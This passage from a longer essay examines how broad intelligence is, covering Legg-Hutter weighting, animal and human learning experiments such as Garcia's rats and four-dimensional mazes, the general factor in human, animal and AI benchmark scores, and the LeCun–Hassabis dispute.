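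Bennett argues that preferring weak rules sets an objective upper limit on intelligence. But the result depends on a fixed vocabulary of statements about the world, and on giving equal weight to every task the vocabulary can express. Bennett defends equal weights by arguing that the environment has no preference among goals. As with other equal weightings, though, the vocabulary determines what there is to count. A vocabulary with separate statements for drizzle, showers and downpours produces more tasks about the weather than one with a single statement for rain. Bennett's result no longer depends on program length, but someone still has to choose the vocabulary.

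The economists Dominitz and Manski have criticised the preference for simplicity itself. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), they say they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely. People also differ greatly over what "simple" means. The criticism is fair if the weights are supposed to be probabilities. It is weaker against Legg and Hutter's other reason for the weights, which is to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. However, that reason also relies on an assumption, that such a preference deserves a reward.

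Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, which starts by eliminating any option if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. They describe this step as almost uncontroversial. But it eliminates no agents when applied across all computable environments, because every agent is Pareto optimal. The hard part is choosing among the remaining options, and they say there is no single best way to do it.

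### Rewards and the interface

The reference machine also determines how much different goals count. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe has no "notion of reward for particular agents", and that a more accurate model would have a separate system for assigning rewards, but they build the rewards into the environments for convenience. Every computable goal is therefore included, but goals that take fewer bits to describe get more weight. An environment that rewards an agent for keeping a patient alive could be paired with one that rewards it for the opposite, and whether the two have equal weight depends on the machine. Legg and Veness chose to make such pairs equal in their test, which is a reasonable convention.

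The interface between agent and environment can matter just as much. Legg and Hutter's agents and environments take turns sending symbols, and the environment waits until the agent answers. Swapping the order of reward and observation made little difference to Legg and Veness's algorithms. But a person would probably find a maze much easier as a picture than as a list of numbers, even if a short program could convert one into the other, so a human score would depend partly on how the examiner presented the environments.

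Legg and Hutter defined general intelligence without a list of human abilities, which is good evidence against the claim that a frame of reference must consist of tasks humans can do. But the weights still have to be chosen, because they depend on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, to make the test resemble the real world. This would be less arbitrary than BF and need not favour humans. Its designer would still have to decide which parts of the world to include, and a bacterium, a bat and a satellite encounter very different ones.

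## Experiments on what people and other animals learn easily, slowly or not at all

People and other animals learn some things much more easily than others. Chollet takes this as evidence that human intelligence, like the human body, is highly specialised. The experiments reveal strong biases, but most show that people learn certain things slowly or need a tool, not that they can't learn them.

### Slow learning and inability

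A learner that can't do a task will fail it however much time the examiner allows, while a slow learner will pass if the time limit is long enough. With a short limit, both get the same score. If general intelligence means the capacity to learn anything given enough time, a single inability counts against a learner but slowness doesn't.

Some tasks are impossible for people only when they have no tools. Chollet lists multiplying 10-digit numbers among the tasks that don't suit the human mind, because it takes more working memory than people have. With pencil and paper, it takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a patient ten-year-old could manage, so whether people can do it depends on whether the examiner allows paper. Chollet accepts that tools and teamwork make people more general, but says they still fall well short of universality. That is true, but Putnam's proof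 means that no computable learner is universal either.

Experiments are better at showing that a learner is slow than that it cannot learn something at all. Every experiment stops after some number of attempts, and a learner that failed might have succeeded with more practice. To show that it could never succeed, a researcher also needs a reason why practice would not help, such as a mathematical proof or the lack of a sense organ.

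### Rats, tastes and shocks

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water from a tube that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Some rats then received electric shocks, while others fell ill, for example from X-rays. The researchers later tested the two cues separately. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats avoided only the bright, noisy water, while the rats that had been ill avoided only the sweet water.

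Many psychologists at the time assumed that an animal could link any cue it noticed with any outcome about equally easily. This experiment is strong evidence against that assumption because each half rules out a simple explanation of the other. If rats noticed tastes more than lights, the shocked rats should have avoided the sweet water too. Several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. Garcia's group then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size but not a particular taste, and illness did the opposite.

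Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness starts hours later, although most other kinds of learning fail with such a long delay. This bias is useful to an animal that might eat poison, and it is probably innate, because laboratory rats have little opportunity to learn it from experience.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing a hard limit on what an animal can learn, but it shows only that the rats did not learn the unnatural pairings in the trials they had. The data would have been the same if rats could learn to connect a taste with a shock but needed a thousand sessions to do it.

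### The shortest route and the longest

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. Ten points have 181,440 possible tours and 20 points have about 6 × 10¹⁶, too many for a person to check one by one. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, Macgregor and Ormerod (1996) gave people problems of both sizes. The participants' tours were close to the best known and, on average, better than 99.9% of random tours.

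People also solve traveling salesperson problems quickly. Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) found in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* that the time people take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this skill to perception in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*. In their account, people see the points as clusters, sketch a route through the clusters, and then refine the details.

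Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, asked people for the longest tour instead. They reasoned that if the skill came from general spatial intelligence, people should be equally good at both tasks. In two experiments, people were significantly worse at finding long tours. They also did worse than the simple rule of always going next to the furthest unvisited point.

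In a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4, the diagonals are 5. The shortest tour of the corners follows the edge and has a length of 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14. The furthest-point rule produces the longest tour, along a diagonal, a long side, the other diagonal and the other long side, with a length of 5 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 18. This tour crosses itself, which the shortest tour on a flat surface never does, so someone looking for a short route can aim for an outline without crossings.

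Finding the longest tour is not always the harder problem for a computer. *Finding Longest Geometric Tours* (Fekete, 2016) shows that if distances follow a grid, like city blocks, a program can find the longest tour in time proportional to the number of points. This suggests that the difference in human performance comes partly from people, not just from the mathematics, although the result doesn't cover straight-line distances on a flat surface.

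Chronicle and colleagues consider their result consistent with a specific, inherent ability to find short routes. But people spend their lives taking short routes and almost never look for long ones, so practice could produce the same difference. The result also doesn't show a hard limit, because anybody with a ruler could follow the rule that outperformed the participants. The participants lacked a method and perhaps a measuring tool.

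### A video game in disguise

Much of what looks like fast learning may be knowledge that people already have. To measure how much this knowledge helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They made versions that looked different but had the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route. They also made a version in which the ladders looked normal but climbing them took an unusual sequence of key presses. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

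| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
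| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual disguises at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. When the researchers combined all the visual disguises, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many people dropped out that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes is probably too low, since those who quit would presumably have taken longer.

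The researchers also tested a learning program designed to explore when rewards are rare, using a smaller game because the full one was too large for it. People finished the smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses, or in two minutes and 6,500 presses when it was disguised. The program took about 4 million actions for either version.

Further disguises of the small game gave similar results, except that the program needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its image network, which treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears. So the program also had an inductive bias, though a much weaker one than the players'.

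At least the people who finished could still learn the game, though more slowly. Even the slow players were fast compared with the program. If they pressed keys at the same rate as in the small game, they made only about 60,000 presses in 20 minutes. So knowledge of what things look like can't explain the whole difference between people and the program. The players could still rely on gravity, the usual arrow keys and the expectation that a game has a goal.

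The experiment doesn't establish how much of this knowledge is innate. Adults recruited online have probably played similar games, and everyone has to learn what a key is for. Dubey and colleagues point out that the expectations that matter most also appear earliest in childhood. Babies expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This is suggestive, but they ranked only a handful of expectations, and two of those mattered about equally.

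Two versions of a game with the same rules can look like the same task to a programmer, but people can take eleven times as long, on average, on one version as on the other. A test that uses familiar pictures therefore favours people, and replacing the pictures with random textures removes much of their advantage.

Expectations can even lower a score. In another game, a robot could walk straight to a princess or first find rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and ended the game by going to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players could have found the hidden rewards, but like AIXI with bad initial weights, they never tried the actions that would have corrected their assumption.

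### Four-dimensional mazes

Chollet also writes that people are "effectively unable" to handle navigation and shape puzzles in four or more dimensions, but cites no experiment that tested this. In 2008, Aflalo and Graziano reported in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* that people can learn to find their way in four dimensions. Five adults practised on their home computers, in mazes with a fourth direction at right angles to the usual three. The researchers named its two ends "hot" and "cold" and coloured them red and blue.

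Each four-dimensional maze was a corridor with four straight sections, one along each dimension. The player had to turn at every bend, and each turn mixed the dimensions, so a corridor that had led towards "hot" might now lead left. The player therefore could not navigate normally while tracking the temperature separately. At the end, the player had to point straight back to the hidden start, and the program displayed the error in degrees.

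Pointing at random gives an average error of 90°. Someone who could reason in only three dimensions could do better by ignoring the first section of the corridor. If all four sections are equally long, the cosine of the error is √3/2, so the error is 30°. For the lengths in the experiment, this strategy gave an average error of 28°. Aflalo and Graziano therefore counted only errors significantly below 28° as good evidence of four-dimensional reasoning.

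Four of the five people met this standard. Their average errors over the last ten mazes were between 7.6° and 16.8°, after total practice of between 98 and 323 minutes. The fifth person finished at 28.1°. Averaging the five people's results shows how much practice helped:

| Dimensions | Error in first ten mazes | Error in last ten mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 19.8° | 5.4° |
| Three | 31.6° | 12.7° |
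| Four | 74.9° | 16.8° |

Chollet's description is accurate for beginners, who were good in two dimensions, worse in three and close to chance in four. But practice slowly reduced the difference between three and four dimensions from about 43° to about 4°.

The individual results also show how easily an experimenter could mistake slow learning for inability. One of the four successful people made no clear progress between about the 20th maze and the 140th, then improved sharply. The person who never met the standard quit after about 160 mazes. If the experiment had ended after 140 mazes, both would have looked incapable of learning four dimensions. Nobody knows whether the person who quit would have improved later.

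*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews three other studies. In one, four adults judged distances and angles in four-dimensional shapes without feedback, and their answers correlated with the correct ones. In a follow-up by Wang, three adults estimated the shapes' four-dimensional volume, again with some success. In the third, 12 people explored a four-dimensional cube for up to three hours and then had to navigate around it. Eight reached at least 70% of their checkpoints, three did poorly and one dropped out.

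Wang objected that people could solve the mazes by algebra, without picturing four-dimensional space. For instance, a player could keep four running totals and swap them at each turn. This is a good objection to the claim that people can *perceive* four dimensions, which none of these studies establishes. The objection matters much less for generality, since someone who reliably points to the start has learned the task, whatever method they used. The samples are too small to show how many people could do this, but even one person who learns the task refutes the claim that humans can't.

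### Inverted, substituted and rerouted senses

Inverting goggles make the world appear upside down. According to Ogmen and colleagues, people who wear them struggle at first but become skilful enough to ride a bicycle through city streets. But the world generally still looks upside down to them, so perception may have a hard limit even when action adapts with practice.

The goggles are weaker evidence of flexibility than the mazes. They swap up and down but leave the geometry of space unchanged, so wearers can reuse old skills once they correct for the swap. Dubey and colleagues made a similar change when they reversed the arrow keys in their game. Players took about 3 minutes instead of 1.8, a much smaller delay than most of the visual disguises caused.

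Sensory substitution devices supply through one sense the information that usually comes through another, for example by turning distances into sounds or vibrations. *Navigation Using Sensory Substitution in Real and Virtual Mazes* describes tests in a walled maze 4.5 metres square and in a virtual copy. The easier layout was an empty room with the exit in the opposite corner, and the harder one had several turns. People made fewer mistakes and hit fewer walls as they practised. They needed a device to get the information but learned to use it, which suggests that people's ability to navigate doesn't depend entirely on sight.

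Researchers led by Mriganka Sur at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into a region that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets were adults, many cells in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In tests published in 2000, the ferrets responded to a light as a light, rather than as a sound, even when only the rewired side of the brain could detect it, although their vision on that side was less sharp.

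The ferret experiments show that the same brain tissue can do different jobs, at least if its input changes early in life. They don't show that a ferret can learn a wider range of tasks, because the animals were learning to see, which ferrets do anyway. The experiments provide no evidence of a hard limit and little evidence about the scope of ferret intelligence.

### Whether evolution could produce a general learner

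The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that a learner with no built-in expectations could not have evolved, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. If an animal had ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there would be ten billion sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take about 317 years. The animal would also need some way to recognise success. Evolution's ultimate measure is how many descendants an animal leaves, but no animal can observe this in time to learn from it. It needs more immediate signs of success, and those that work well for finding food work poorly for choosing a mate.

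Garcia's rats illustrate the argument. A rat that considered every light, sound and taste of the past six hours equally might need many poisonings to find the cause, and it would be unlikely to survive even a few. The argument is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

This is a strong case against a completely blank learner, but it doesn't show that built-in expectations have to be narrow. The expectation that things that look alike behave alike is useful for food, predators and video games, and a preference for simple patterns is even broader.

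The main reply is that changing environments favour broad learning. A fixed response to one kind of fruit becomes useless if the fruit disappears, while an animal that can learn what is edible may survive. Chollet adds that natural selection passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. Human genes therefore can't contain detailed knowledge of everything people do. Selection for adaptability can also produce abilities that no ancestor needed. Chollet's examples include climbing Everest, playing the piano and solving linear algebra problems. Navigating the four-dimensional mazes is another example.

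But adaptability can also slow a learner down. Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a learner following driving directions from a teacher who occasionally assumes that parallel streets meet. If it practises with this teacher, it should learn to check which geometry each instruction assumes. On real roads, where such instructions almost never occur, the checking wastes time. Selection should therefore favour breadth only as far as the environment varies. This fits the experiments, in which people are fast at what their surroundings have prepared them for and slow at much else.

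Hansen concludes that researchers can build general artificial intelligence only by matching its abilities and environments to those of humans. The trade-off supports only the weaker conclusion that a learner benefits from expectations that suit the tasks it will face, which need not be human ones. Human expectations would help a machine that has to follow a person's instructions, but could slow down one that has to find its way in four dimensions.

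## The general factor in the test scores of people, animals and AI systems

People learn some things far more easily than others, yet someone who does well on one intelligence test usually does well on the rest. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability explains it. The pattern is the best-known empirical reason to speak of general intelligence, because it could have been otherwise. For example, people who are good with words could have been worse than average with numbers.

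The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores and predicts school results, job performance, income and longevity. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. This means g is not specific to one set of tests, but psychologists still disagree about what it measures.

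### Extracting the factor

A researcher gives the same battery of tests to many people, rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and spread, and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person, called the first principal component. Its share of the total variation shows how well one number summarizes all the scores. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first removes the variation specific to each test.

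If every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component weights the tests equally, and its share of the total variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. This is 55% for ten tests that correlate at 0.5, compared with 10% for ten uncorrelated tests.

Krakauer distinguishes this statistical regularity, "psychometric g", from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate. The calculation shows only that psychometric g exists.

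### Thomson's sampling model

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose people have 1,000 small abilities that vary independently, and each test score is the sum of a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities. Each score's variance comes from 500 abilities, and the covariance of two scores comes from the 250 they share, so their correlation is about 250/500, or 0.5.

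The first component of ten such tests would account for 55% of the variation, which is within the usual range for people. Yet only about one ability in a thousand would affect all ten tests.

The tests can draw on different numbers of abilities. If one draws on a share p of the abilities and another on a share q, their correlation is √p × √q. For shares of 64% and 25%, this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A single general ability would produce the same correlation if it correlated at 0.8 with the first test and 0.5 with the second, so the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

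Agreement between batteries doesn't settle the matter either. In Thomson's model, when each test draws on half the abilities, the total scores on two separate batteries of K tests each correlate at K/(K + 1). The correlation is 0.91 for batteries of ten tests and 0.95 for twenty. Both totals come close to measuring the sum of all 1,000 abilities, so they rank people in nearly the same order.

Thomson's model shows only what is possible, and its random draw is unrealistic. Kovacs and Conway proposed a more plausible version in 2016, in which many tests share a few broad processes, such as control of attention, and also use narrower ones. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* observes that psychologists have largely ignored sampling theory but can't easily dismiss it, since nobody seems able to design a test that measures only one thing. In another theory, mutualism, separate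 abilities become correlated because they help one another develop. Under either theory, g could summarise test scores without causing them, much as a share index summarises companies' share prices.

### Chollet's comparison with fitness

Even if g reflects a real general ability in people, that ability might be general only by human standards. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. If researchers tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would probably all correlate, and a general factor of physical fitness would emerge. But human bodies are unfit for almost everywhere in the universe, and even a very fit person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus, in Jupiter's atmosphere or in interstellar space.

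Chollet concludes that human intellect follows the same pattern. The comparison is a strong argument against treating g as evidence of universal intelligence, because one factor can dominate even a narrow battery of tests. It is weaker evidence that minds are as specialised as bodies. Most of the universe's volume is empty space, and volume is a poor guide to how many tasks matter. Human minds have also extended the range of human bodies, for example by designing the suits that let astronauts work in orbit.

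### General factors in other species

*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, which suggests that g is not a by-product of schooling or written tests. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that the factor usually explains 30–60% of the variation in animals. More recently, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) added pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. They chose pigeons partly because researchers often test them on tasks similar to those used with humans and other primates. Researchers can also do experiments on the causes of g in animals that would be impossible in people.

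Some of these reports may be weaker evidence than they look. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, the usual criterion for a general factor is a single factor that every task contributes to positively and that explains more than 30% of the variation. Suppose 20 animals take four unrelated tests. The first component must explain at least 25% of the variation, and chance correlations will usually push it past 30%. All four tests will contribute in the same direction about one time in eight. A small study can therefore find a general factor by chance, though chance is an unlikely explanation for similar results in so many species.

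Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but thought that researchers still had to test this interpretation. Much of the debate about animals repeats the debate about people. If every task in a battery rewards an animal for linking a cue with food, a factor may reflect only how quickly the animal forms such links. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until further tests validate it. The researchers began testing the factor by comparing it with the dogs' tendency to explore and interest in new things.

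Psychologists support their interpretation of g in people by showing that it predicts success in life, but this doesn't always carry over to animals. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that wild birds with higher general performance tended to be less successful at raising chicks that left the nest. An ability that helps people succeed at school and work may be linked to disadvantages in another way of life.

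### Macphail's hypothesis

A general factor within a species can't show whether that species is more intelligent than another. Pigeons might differ among themselves along one dimension, as people do, but it might not be the same dimension, and the two groups' scores might not be comparable. Researchers can also look for correlations across species, but *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, warns that these might be spurious. For example, a species that is calm around experimenters could do better on every test.

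In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates do not differ in intellect, with an exception for humans because they have language. The hypothesis is hard to refute, even though it sounds implausible. If a goldfish fails a task that a rat can do, it may be because the fish can't see the cue clearly, doesn't care enough about the reward or finds the required movement unnatural. An experimenter can vary all three, but can't try every combination.

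Macphail's hypothesis is useful for prompting researchers to seek better evidence, but it is much less convincing as a conclusion, because failing to prove that two species differ doesn't show that they are equal.

Which species looks clever can depend on the task. Garcia's rats would seem slow in a test that paired tastes with shocks and quick in one that paired tastes with illness. Chollet argues that people readily see intelligence in tool use and language but not in octopus camouflage, which is also complex and adaptable. Problems that use levers, hidden objects and human gestures will favour animals with hands, good eyesight or a history of living with people. Redesigning each task to suit each species removes some of this advantage, but then the examiner has to judge whether the versions are equally hard.

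### One dimension across AI benchmarks

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of problems, as a test. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores among 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science.

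These shares are higher than the 40–60% usual in people, but the comparison is misleading because the models come from different years. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything. A psychologist who tested people aged 4 to 20 together would find a very strong general factor for the same reason. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates tends to raise such figures.

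Krakauer therefore split the models by release period and used four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven released in the following months, and 64% among four released after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models built for long reasoning had begun to separate from those that relied on broad recall. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it. Their scores can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

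Other analyses find more than one dimension. Burnell and colleagues identified three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test batteries that don't cover enough kinds of ability, and suggests that AI systems may need different tests from humans.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a broader set of benchmarks and finds that the first component accounts for only about half the variation. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and completing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

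Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds produce similar benchmark scores. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding and office work did not bring equal strength in mathematics. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data.

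### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns many benchmark scores into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one a unit below scores 27%.

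A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through the models released between them. The formula leaves the units and the zero point open, so Epoch AI fixed them for the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

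The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't be evidence that only one exists. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture everything about a model's capabilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, their formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places from images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

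Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index now uses a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

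The ranking of models can change with the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first led the general index, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A high score also doesn't guarantee success outside the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the index's top two models some of Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

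### What the general factor depends on

A general factor depends first on which problems the battery contains. If it contained every possible problem, the scores could not all correlate positively. By the no-free-lunch theorems, every learner has the same total score across all problems, so the total has no variance. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. If learners differ on individual problems, the covariances must have a negative sum, so some pairs of problems must correlate negatively. In the breakfast example, "repeat yesterday" is perfect on TTT and poor on TNT, while "reverse yesterday" does the opposite.

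A task that everyone fails or everyone finds easy can't contribute to the factor, because the scores don't vary. A psychologist would therefore learn almost nothing about g by asking people to multiply ten-digit numbers without paper, however important that skill might be to another kind of mind. A large factor is also poor evidence that the ability behind it is broad, because a narrow set of tests can produce one too. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 AI models only on creativity, in six areas such as storytelling, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variation.

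The general factor, g, depends on the population tested as much as on the test battery. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes a sample of test-takers, not the generality of any one of them. A hundred identical machines that could each do every task would have no general factor, because their scores would be the same. A hundred pocket calculators of varying speed would have a very strong general factor on timed tests of addition, division and square roots, although they could only do arithmetic. Mixing populations can also break up a general factor. For example, most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while the reverse is true of many AI models.

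People choose both the tests in a battery and the population that takes them. Chollet notes that intelligence tests include only tasks humans can do, and that psychologists validate them against things humans value, such as success at school. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. These criteria are reasonable for a measure of useful AI, but they reflect human interests. AI developers also influence scores in a way no human test-taker can, because they know many of the benchmarks in advance and build their next models to do well on them. The general factor in AI scores therefore partly measures what developers have decided to improve.

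## The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over human intelligence

A general factor in test scores can't show how broad human intelligence is, because the tests contain only tasks that people can do. In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers disagreed publicly about that breadth. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said that human intelligence is highly specialised, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that it is extremely general. Much of the disagreement came from different frames of reference. LeCun was considering every possible task with limited resources, while Hassabis was considering every computable task with unlimited resources.

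### The exchange

LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, even though human intelligence is specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He had held this view for years. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk from February 2025 in which he called "AGI" "kind of a misnomer" and said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

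Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorems require any finite system to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that generality depends on what a system's architecture could learn in principle, and that brains are "extremely general" by that standard.

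LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He also gave a calculation to show that a brain could perform very few of all possible visual tasks.

### Counting visual tasks

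In the calculation, a visual task is a yes-or-no question about the signals in one optic nerve, such as whether they come from a cat. With three nerve fibres, each either on or off, there are eight possible patterns. A task assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 tasks, just as there were 256 ways to label the eight kinds of oatmeal bowl. A real optic nerve has about a million fibres, which gives 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks.

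LeCun then estimated the brain's capacity at 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, allowing 32 bits for each of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Two brains that perform different tasks must differ in at least one bit, so such brains can perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different tasks, a vanishingly small share of the total. He had made an earlier version of the argument in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, where he concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized". There he gave the number of tasks as 2^1,000,000, which is actually the number of patterns. The correct number of tasks is larger, which makes the share even smaller.

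The conclusion about the share is right even if the estimate of the brain is far off. If each synapse needed a trillion times as many bits, the share would still be practically zero. But the same is true of every finite machine. To hold any possible task, a machine needs one bit of memory for each pattern, and the number of patterns doubles with each extra fibre.

| Machine | Memory in bits | Most fibres for which it could hold any task |
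|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a terabyte of storage | 8 × 10¹² | 42 |
| Human brain, on LeCun's estimate | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 51 |
| One bit on every atom in the observable universe | about 10⁸⁰ | 265 |

A computer made from the whole observable universe would therefore be ridiculously specialised too. The count also measures memory rather than intelligence. LeCun's figure for the brain equals 400 terabytes, so a rack of hard drives, which can't learn anything, would score as high as a person.

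Nearly all the tasks in LeCun's total have no structure to learn, so knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others. Someone who looked at ten images a second for 80 years would see about 25 billion, and could only guess the answers for the rest. LeCun's total gives each of these tasks the same weight as recognising a cat. The no-free-lunch theorems also weight all tasks equally, and under that weighting no learner can be general.

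LeCun knows that most of these tasks look random to people, but he suspects this is partly due to human limitations. On the AI Podcast, he gave the example of a gas. Physicists can measure its pressure and temperature but not the movement of every molecule, and they treat what they don't know as heat. He said those movements may have very strong structure that humans cannot perceive.

Hidden structure would be much better evidence of human specialisation, since a different kind of mind might learn it. But the calculation can't show that there is more of it than a brain could handle. Fewer than 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) tasks have a program shorter than 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, because there are not enough programs that short, and this number is no more than LeCun's limit for the brain. As far as the calculation shows, a brain could have room for every task whose description would fit inside it. Experiments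 on particular tasks are needed to find out which of them people can learn.

### A scrambled optic nerve

LeCun proposed an imaginary experiment of this kind on the same podcast. He would cut a baby's optic nerve and insert a device that connects each fibre to a fixed, randomly chosen place in the brain. He says the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, but after the rewiring, signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart.

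This is a better argument than the calculation, because the scrambled signals contain exactly the same information as normal ones. Undoing the shuffle requires only a list of which fibre goes where. For a million fibres, that list takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, a tiny part of 400 terabytes. If the child failed, the cause would be the brain's inductive bias rather than a lack of room.

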